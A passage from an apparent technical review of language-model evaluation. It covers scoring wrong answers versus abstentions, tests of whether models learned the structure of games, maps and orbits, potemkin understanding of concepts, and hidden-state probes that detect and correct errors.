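Developers could publish much more without running new tests. The shares of right, wrong and missing answers are enough to calculate a score for any penalty on wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per 100 questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores −56.2. GPT-5-mini scores higher at any penalty above about 0.08. These scores come from answers given without a stated penalty, and a model might abstain more if the prompt stated one. If developers also published the result of every attempt at every question, others could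 calculate pass^k and see which errors recur.

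## Has the model learned the structure of its task?

Board games, street maps and planetary orbits have known rules, so an evaluator can work out which state a sequence of moves leads to and what can follow. Researchers use these domains to check whether a model's behaviour fits the true states and rules. A model's world model is the set of states and rules that its behaviour implies.

Counting how often a model's next move is legal can be a weak test of whether it has learned the structure of its task. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with cumulative Connect-4, a game in which two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 disks, there are $1001^7$ possible combinations of column heights, and $1000^7$ of them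 (99.3%) have no full column. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would therefore make a legal move in over 99% of these states.

### States and the moves that separate them

A deterministic finite automaton describes such a domain exactly. It has a finite set of states, a starting state and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the move. In cumulative Connect-4, the state is the number of disks in each column.

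A tiny version of the game has two columns that hold two disks each. The sequences "1, 2" and "2, 1" both put one disk in each column, so exactly the same moves can follow them. An empty board and a board with one disk in column 1 both allow a next move in either column, so checking one move cannot tell them apart. Checking the continuation "1, 1" does distinguish them, because it is legal on the empty board but overfills column 1 on the other.

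The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalises this example. In an automaton with no redundant states, for any two states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long. For one pair of boards in the seven-column game, the shortest continuation that distinguishes them has four moves, but about $8.8\times10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish them.

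### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from the theorem. Both depend on which continuations a model accepts. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold $\varepsilon$, which they mostly set to 0.01.

Sequence compression tests whether a model treats two routes to the same state alike. The evaluator picks a state and two different sequences that lead to it, samples 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence, and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. Compression precision is the share of pairs that pass across many states.

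Sequence distinction tests whether a model separates sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states. Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are legal only after $s_1$, and $B$ the members of $D$ that contain no shorter one at their start. Let $D_m$ and $B_m$ be the corresponding sets for the continuations that the model accepts. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap D_m|}{|B|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|B_m\cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

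Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. A model needs high scores on both the compression and distinction tests. The random Connect-4 program, for example, accepts every move after every sequence, so its compression precision is 1 but its distinction recall is 0.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models that give directions in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on each of three sets of examples. Each example listed a start, a destination and the directions between them, such as "N" or "SE". The first set had the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, the second had the shortest routes under simulated traffic,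 and the third had random walks through the streets.

The models gave good directions for pairs of start and destination that were absent from their training data. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A probe could also read the current intersection from the hidden states over 90% of the time. The new tests gave much lower scores:

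| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A compression precision of 0.10 means that the model usually accepted different continuations after two routes to the same intersection, even when the destination was also the same. The model's hidden states contained the car's location, but its next outputs also depended on the route the car had taken. Looking only one turn ahead hides this problem. The model trained on random walks had a compression precision of 1.00 on single-turn continuations but 0.50 on full ones.

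These faults affect a driver who has to leave the planned route. In one test, random legal turns replaced some of each model's directions, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. Routes in its training data average about 38 directions, so at 1% roughly a third of routes would contain a detour. About 30% of routes became invalid, so a single detour was probably enough to ruin most of the routes that contained one. The model trained on random walks still gave valid routes 74% of the time when the chance of a detour was 75%.

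The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their program added a false street only when a route could not be drawn with real ones. For the model trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. To check whether random errors in otherwise correct directions could produce such a map, the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

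### Real games and random games

The board game Othello shows the same contrast between kinds of training data. Vafa and colleagues tested two models from earlier work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both did well on the older tests, which check whether a model's moves are legal and whether a probe can recover the board state. On the new tests, the championship model had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, compared with 0.98 and 1.00 for the synthetic model. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' choices, the championship model completed 5% of games without an illegal move, while the synthetic model completed 97%.

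A likely reason is that expert data contains few bad moves. A model trained only on strong games gives a low probability to both illegal moves and legal but foolish ones, and nothing in its training separates the two. Its low scores therefore result partly from learning to play well. This does not explain the failures after detours, where the models output illegal moves.

The scores also depend on the threshold. In a separate run, the Manhattan model trained on random walks had these results:

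| Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts so much that it starts to resemble the random Connect-4 program. No threshold makes the model's world model coherent, as Vafa and colleagues point out, but the model looks far closer to having learned the map at 0.0001 than at 0.1, and there is no obviously correct threshold. The ranking of the three training sets is more robust, since random walks did best under nearly every setting they tried.

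### Inductive bias probes

Compression and distinction examine a finished model on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead examine how a model learns something new. Any small dataset is consistent with many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them over others. If a model has learned the states of a domain, it should tend towards rules that depend on those states. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, although it involves no classifier on hidden states. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

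1. Assign each state of the domain a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to predict the labels of 100 sequences.
3. Record its predictions on other sequences.
4. Start again from the original model with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The first measure, R-IB, is the inductive bias towards respecting state, and the second, D-IB, is the bias towards distinguishing state:

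$$\text{R-IB}=P\bigl(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\bigl(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\bigr)$$

R-IB and D-IB are both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that predicts 1 for every input has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0.

Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and moves along it. "Right, right, left" and "right" both end at the second position, so a model that has learned the positions should give both sequences the same label. A transformer trained on such walks always made a legal top prediction, but its R-IB was only 0.48 and its D-IB 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, did better, with an R-IB of 0.78 and a D-IB of 0.92.

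On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. To see what it had learned instead of the full board, the researchers separated pairs of different boards by whether they had the same legal next moves. D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the rest, so the model was more likely to confuse boards with the same legal next moves, which it doesn't need to tell apart to predict a legal move.

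Training on Othello games still helped the transformer answer other questions about the board. After further training to predict whether black or white had more pieces, it answered correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same network without the earlier training on games. The model had evidently learned a good deal about the board, even if its inductive bias did not follow the board's exact state.

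### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravity

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues ask whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would go by fitting an ellipse, without any notion of force. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems. The force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

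$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then ran the inductive bias probe with simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In this test, the model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

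Next they fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. A light planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so no model could work out the force from the path alone. For this reason, they included two known force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, leaving only the distance to vary within a system. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was

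$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't involve distance at all. When a simple nearest-neighbour method received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were sufficient for a learner that has the right state. Two bodies of similar mass, where each affects the other's motion more, gave another wrong formula.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the original design caused much of this failure. The 2025 model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. A linear readout of the model's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues made three changes:

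- They gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- They added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors would not build up when the model continued its own predictions.
- They limited the model to the last two positions.

The limit of two positions comes from Newton's mechanics. If $\vec r_i$ is the position at step $i$, $\vec a_i$ the acceleration and $\Delta t$ a short time step, then

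$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx 2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}+\vec a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A model that receives only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse unless it also has some equivalent of the force. With this limit, Liu and colleagues could read the force from the activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for the force was about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The model with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately, so predicting well did not require it to switch from ellipses to forces.

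Liu and colleagues showed that transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but this does not overturn the earlier result. They found the force in the activations but did not repeat the test of whether a model uses it when learning a new task. Their data were also simpler, because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, while in the 2025 data the stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the sun. If the star's mass is unknown, two positions don't determine the next one, so limiting the model to two positions would not work there. Choosing that limit also required knowing the form of the law in advance, and a scientist looking for an unknown law would not know it.

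### Searching for an illegal move

The compression and distinction tests need a threshold to define what a model accepts. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids a threshold by looking only at the move a model actually makes. It calls a model sound if its move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample proves a model unsound.

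Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, using six collections of games and four training methods. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on their test sets. Each model then played against opponents that used only legal moves to try to provoke an illegal one. The strongest opponent picks the legal move that maximizes the probability the model would assign to an illegal reply. It played 1,000 games against each model, starting from ten-move openings in the model's training data.

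No model was sound. With ordinary next-token training, the model trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 97% of games, and the model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did so in about 39%. The Lichess model's rate rose to 67% when games began with 20 random legal moves, and to 86% when they began with 60. Its rate had been lower partly because its own sensible moves kept the game in positions like those in its training data.

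These results differ from those for Manhattan and Othello, where models learned the rules better from random data. The Lichess model failed less often after 60 random moves than the model trained on random games did from its familiar openings. But the Lichess collection was larger, and chess has far more complicated rules than a street map, so 10 million random games may be too few. Balogh and Jelasity found that more data made models more reliable whatever the type of game.

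The choice of opponent also affects the result. Vafa and colleagues also tested their Manhattan models with the least likely legal turn at each detour. In chess, choosing the least likely legal move provoked illegal moves about as often as choosing moves at random. A model that makes no illegal moves against a weak opponent may make them against a better one, and even the best search cannot prove that no counterexample exists. Many models also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess do not change at that point.

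### Language models and concepts without a rule book

All these tests require an evaluator to know the domain's true structure. The compression and distinction tests also require that structure to be a finite automaton, while the search for illegal moves needs only a way to check legality. Nobody knows the true structure of medicine or contract law, but an evaluator can still use part of the compression test wherever two histories clearly lead to the same state. For example, adding a row to a database and then deleting it restores the original state, so an assistant should answer the next question as if neither change had happened.

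Most of the models in these experiments were also small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and trained for a single domain. Vafa and colleagues did test eight general language models in 2024, on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression precision was only 0.21, and scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These models are long outdated, and the test was strict. A pair of histories failed if the model's verdicts differed on any of five continuations. If a model gave the right verdict 90% of the time, with independent errors, two verdicts would agree 82% of the time, and all five pairs would agree only 37% of the time ($0.82^5$). A low score could therefore come from occasional errors or from an incoherent representation of the seating. In a small test in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini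 2.5 Pro mostly failed to fill in missing force values for five solar systems. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to concepts such as a haiku or the sunk cost fallacy. A few exam questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, can usually recognise one. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong.

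Let an interpretation $f$ mark each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. For a keystone $S$, any human interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere. A model may have an interpretation that no person would have, so it can agree with $f^*$ on $S$ and still differ from it elsewhere. An exam designed for people is a reliable test of a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble people's.

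Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. These definitions served as the keystones, and 94.2% of them were correct. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but failed to complete a poem in it. Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The classification figure is twice the error rate, because guessing would be right half the time, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

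These results show a gap between defining a concept and using it, but the explanation for the gap is less certain. A person who can define a Shakespearean sonnet might also write a faulty one. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make, but a human error rate on the same tasks would be stronger evidence. They also ran a simulation in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before it was credited with understanding. With this stricter requirement, performance on further examples improved only modestly.

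Two checks need no human grading. In the first, a model writes an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and later judges which it is. In the second, it answers new questions related to one it got right and then grades its own answers. Both scores are scaled so that 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance. The researchers describe the second score as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, since a model can also approve its own wrong answers. The second score averaged 0.62, so the grade was not the expected one about 31% of the time.

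The two checks rank the models very differently. GPT-4o had the worst score on the first, 0.64, but a better than average 0.46 on the second. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 on the first but had the worst score on the second, 0.86. If both checks measured a single trait called understanding, their rankings should be more alike. A developer who wants to know whether a model can apply a concept would learn more from testing the specific use they care about.

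## Can errors be read from hidden states?

Someone with access to a model's hidden states can train a probe on them to predict whether an answer is wrong. The probe often detects errors far better than chance on questions similar to its training questions, but it is much less reliable on other kinds. Part of a good score can also come from a trivial feature such as the length of the answer.

### Building an error probe

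1. Ask the model several thousand questions with known answers. Label each reply $y=1$ if it is wrong and $y=0$ if it is right.
2. Record the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the answer.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the hidden states and labels from one part of the questions.
4. Repeat this for other layers and positions, and use a second part of the questions to choose the best combination.
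5. Measure the AUROC on a third part, which played no role in the fitting or the choice.

The logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

$$p(\text{wrong}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Fitting finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where the last term discourages large weights. With two activations, $h=(1,2)$, $w=(0.5,-1)$ and $b=0.5$, the sum is −1 and the probability of an error is 0.27.

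Researchers usually prefer a linear probe like this one to a larger classifier because it can compute so little by itself. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers and the model's answer to their sum. A large classifier could learn to do the addition and catch the errors, even if nothing in the model marked the answer as wrong. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it detects errors, the model must already have computed most of what separates right answers from wrong ones. However, a hidden state in a model with 7 billion weights typically has 4,096 entries, and a linear probe on that many entries can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, so its accuracy on its own training data is not evidence that the model represents errors.

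### True and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether a model's hidden state shows if a prewritten sentence is true. They took most of their facts from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. They ran 6,084 statements on six topics through two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a small neural network to separate true from false statements using the hidden state. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

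Average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever of five layers did best on the test topics. At the last layer, accuracy was 64% for OPT and 71% for Llama. The same kind of classifier trained on BERT vectors scored only 54%, which suggests that the wording alone did not reveal the labels.

The probability OPT gave a sentence was a poor substitute for the classifier's estimate of whether it was true. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence more often. The classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second a 62% chance.

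The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT had generated. It still ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, but its accuracy was only 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. It called about 70% of the statements true when fewer than half were, so it needed a stricter threshold. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of these statements to choose one, accuracy on the rest rose to as much as 71%.

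*Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that classifiers trained only on affirmative statements do not generalise to negated ones. One possible reason is that they learn whether terms such as "hydrogen" and "1" belong together, which indicates truth in "The atomic number of hydrogen is 1" but falsehood in "The atomic number of hydrogen is not 1". Linear classifiers trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic did transfer to other topics and to new types of statement.

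### Errors in a model's own answers

A chatbot's answers are longer and less uniform than sentences from a table, so it matters where the probe looks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion weights answer freely on ten datasets. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", changing "Hartford" would make the answer wrong, while changing "iconic" would not. The researchers therefore located the exact answer in each reply, often with the help of another model, and probed its last token. For Mistral-7b-instruct, this gave the following AUROCs:

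| Position of the probe | Trivia | Pronoun resolution | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The value in the first row is surprisingly high, given that the model has not yet written anything. A probe at that point can only estimate how likely the model is to answer the question correctly, so it gives the same score to a right and a wrong answer sampled for the same question.

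Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, but the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because they treated a reversed signal as still a signal. Someone who applies a probe to new data without labels would not know to reverse it. Even with this adjustment, the transferred probes rarely did better than a simple score from the model's logits. They transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, for example from one set of factual questions to another. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a single signal of truth.

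The same team also used probes to choose between answers. They sampled 30 replies to each question and chose the one the probe rated most likely to be right, which raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. On trivia questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer but sometimes the right one, the gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The model's hidden states distinguished the right answer from the others, even though its usual way of picking words made a wrong answer more likely.

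### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

Labelling thousands of answers as right or wrong is expensive, and a probe trained on those labels may learn patterns specific to one dataset. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. For each training question, they stored the hidden state from one reply, then sampled ten more replies and calculated their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups at the threshold that made the values within each group as similar as possible. For example, values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 1.9 would be split between 0.2 and 1.5. The probe learned to predict a question's group from the stored hidden state. No step requires a known correct answer, and after training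 the probe needs only one reply instead of ten.

These probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they used the hidden state before the reply began. As a check, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B each trivia question with a passage that contained the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data contained no such passages.

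The entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the questions were familiar. On unfamiliar tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. A correctness probe may learn only which subjects the model is bad at in one dataset. Sampling ten answers and computing semantic entropy directly was still more accurate than either kind of probe.

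*INSIDE* (2024) also samples several answers but compares their hidden states instead of their meanings. It represents each answer by a vector taken from inside the model and calculates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors. The EigenScore is the logarithm of the determinant of this matrix, which equals the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{EigenScore}=\log\det\Sigma=\sum_i\log\lambda_i$$

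The eigenvalues measure how far the answers spread along each main direction. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the score is 1.39. If the answers nearly coincide and both eigenvalues are 0.1, the score is −4.6. A high score means the answers differ more, which suggests that the model is guessing. The method needs neither labels nor a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it needs the extra samples.

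*D-Score* (2026) uses neither the samples nor the trained classifier. It measures how many directions the hidden states spread across over the course of a single text. The paper argues that false claims pull the states in conflicting directions. The method targets only hallucinations, defined as unsupported claims that the model internally represents as unlikely to be true, rather than errors in general.

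### Confident errors

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, so a probe trained to predict semantic entropy learns to rate such an answer as unlikely to be wrong. Correctness probes could in principle do better, but Orgad and colleagues found that this kind of error is harder to identify from hidden states. They trained further probes to predict from a single answer how the model would behave over 30 samples. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the same wrong answer appeared in at least half of the samples.

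*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the two names often occur together in its training data. It has retrieved a strong association, much as it does when it correctly names Paris as the capital of France. The hidden states for such errors largely overlap with those for correct answers, and standard detectors fail to separate them. A probe with a good overall AUROC may therefore detect mostly guesses and miss errors based on learned associations.

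Probes on newer and larger models still find a signal in familiar kinds of questions. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, 2025) predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. The signal was strongest in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. When models replied "I don't know" without being told that they could, their hidden states tended to lie towards the low-confidence end of the direction used for this prediction. But much of the detailed evidence on transfer and error types comes from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the numbers may not carry over to much larger ones.

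### Controls

The split between training and test data has to keep all answers to a question, including answers to rewordings of it, on the same side. If an evaluator samples 30 answers to each question and divides the answers at random, nearly every test question also appears in the training data. The probe can then score well by recognising questions that the model tends to fail.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another safeguard, control tasks, in 2019. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 90% on the real task, a control score of 85% suggests that it could have memorised most of what it needed, while a control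 score of 55% makes the result more convincing.

Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check by shuffling their true and false labels. Accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, and they concluded that their classifier lacked the capacity to memorise the data completely. But it had about 1.1 million weights for roughly 5,000 training statements, so it more likely fell short because they stopped training after five passes through the data. The test on a new topic is better evidence that the classifier had not just memorised its examples.

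Surface cues need separate checks because a proper split and a control task may not rule them out. For example, response length predicted errors to some extent in Mason and Anand's experiments, because invented answers tended to be wordier than recalled facts. Hidden states can carry information about a token's position, so a probe could appear to detect errors while only detecting length. Evaluators can train a second classifier on length, topic and question type alone and measure how much the probe improves on it, or compare only right and wrong answers of the same length.

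Kossen and colleagues found such a cue in their own results. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, their probes predicted the semantic entropy of Llama-2-7B very well, even from early layers. Many of the questions are yes-no questions, which limits how much the model's answers can differ. A probe that only detected yes-no questions would therefore have scored well.

A probe must also be tested on kinds of errors absent from its training data. If it was trained on wrong names and dates, testing it on arithmetic errors shows whether it detects errors in general or only confusion about names and dates. Probes transferred poorly between the ten datasets, so a good AUROC on one dataset is not enough to show that a probe is a general-purpose detector.

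### Reading the right answer during a failure

In the experiment by Ravulapalli and colleagues described in the first section, models had to recall which obligation was paired with an entity in the prompt. When the models failed, a probe identified the right obligation 19.6 percentage points more often than chance. The researchers split each run's 600 trials into three equal parts, for fitting the probe, choosing the layer and testing. The chosen layer differed between repeated runs for 10 of the 16 models, so choosing it on the test data could have exaggerated the results.

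The probe recovered 65% of the missed answers for OPT-1.3B but only 8% for Pythia-410M. It beat guessing on 12 of the 14 models with enough failures to measure, and generally did better on models that were better at the task (a rank correlation of 0.63). The two most accurate models made only about 4 and 11 errors per 200 trials, too few to give a figure for them.

A probe might score above chance by always picking the most recently mentioned obligation, for example. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each entity in turn. A probe that relied on the list alone would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The probes' answers changed with the question, and their accuracy was on average 37.1 percentage points above that rate. This check included trials that the models got right, so it shows that the probes can recover the pairing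 in general, but not how well they do so when the models fail.

The experiment also produced an error detector. If the probe names one obligation and the model outputs another, something has probably gone wrong. The researchers multiplied the probe's confidence by 1 when the two agreed and by −1 when they did not:

| Probe's answer | Model's answer | Probe's confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
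| repair | repair | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| repair | deliver | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| repair | deliver | 0.3 | −0.3 |

A low signed score signals an error. Across the 16 models, the score's AUROC was 0.079 higher (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126) than that of the model's confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest logits. Without the sign, the probe's confidence added only 0.003, which could be chance. The probe's confidence alone is not evidence that the model is right, because the probe is often right when the model is wrong. Entropy, which requires no probe, was a stronger baseline, and the signed score's advantage over it was too small to distinguish from zero.

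The detector also still worked after modest changes to the task. On six models, the researchers fitted a probe once and then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or its amount. The average gain over the model's confidence was 0.100. When they combined two changes, the gain stayed positive on five models but was negative on OLMoE-1B-7B. The detector transferred better than error probes did between datasets, but every test used a slight variation of the same task.

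### Acting on what the probe finds

Ravulapalli and colleagues then tried to correct the failures. For each obligation $c$, they averaged the hidden states of the training trials where $c$ was the right answer, which gives a vector $\mu_c$. When the probe's answer $\hat c$ differed from the model's answer $e$, they pushed the hidden state from one average towards the other and let the remaining layers run:

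$$h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e}{\lVert\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e\rVert}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the push is half as long as the hidden state itself. When the probe and the model agreed, nothing changed. The method never uses the correct answer during the test. These trials had 256 tokens of code-like distraction and six pairs, so guessing among the listed obligations would be right 16.7% of the time.

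Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). The results for five of them show how much the effect varied:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Failures repaired | Right answers kept | Failures repaired with the true answer as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% → 75% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% → 76% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
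| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% → 42% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% → 29% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% → 90% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

The method can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, repairing failures raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but the push also spoiled correct answers, which lowered it by about 12. For DeepSeek-Coder, even a push towards the true answer repaired only 18% of the failures, so a better probe would have helped little at that layer.

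Random pushes of the same size repaired between 2% and 18% of failures across the eight models, so the direction of the push matters, not just the fact that it disturbs the hidden state. The intervention is good evidence that the decoded information can change the answer, but weaker evidence about why the model failed to use it, since the push delivers the probe's answer to the later layers in a much stronger form. Writing the probe's answer into the prompt also raised accuracy, by 20.5 percentage points on average in a separate test of six models. The output was no less sensitive to the relevant direction on failures, so the researchers could not attribute the errors to later layers being insensitive to the information.

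Similar corrections have failed elsewhere. Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical task, in which probes detected errors but changing the activations did not fix them. In their own replication on four small models outside the Pythia family, the correction fixed at most 19% of failures. The replication used a fixed layer and strength instead of tuning them for each model.

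The task is also artificial. Every answer is a single token from a list of 25 words, so the probe's answer can be compared directly with the model's. A paragraph of advice or a program has no such list. The researchers also tried prompts in which a later instruction replaced an earlier obligation, a kind of change that an assistant editing files or rescheduling meetings has to track all the time. When the models failed on these prompts, the probe did little better than guessing.

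## How much do hidden states add to what the output shows?

The value of a probe on hidden states depends on how much it improves on the information an evaluator already has. A probe with an AUROC of 0.94 is of little use if a detector that uses only the answer's text and token probabilities reaches 0.99 and the probe catches no errors that this detector misses. In the few studies that measure this improvement, hidden states usually help, but often only slightly, and the improvement shrinks as the comparison gets fairer.

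### The added gain

Let $S$ be the best detector that uses only output-side signals, and $S+H$ the same detector with hidden states added. The added gain is

$$\Delta_H=\text{AUROC}(S+H)-\text{AUROC}(S)$$

How much a hidden-state probe adds to an output-side detector depends on how much their signals overlap, as well as on the probe's own AUROC. Suppose the output-side detector has an AUROC of 0.85. A probe that also reaches 0.85 adds nothing if it tracks exactly the same uncertainty. Adding a probe that reaches only 0.65 from an independent signal would raise the AUROC to about 0.87, if both scores follow normal distributions.

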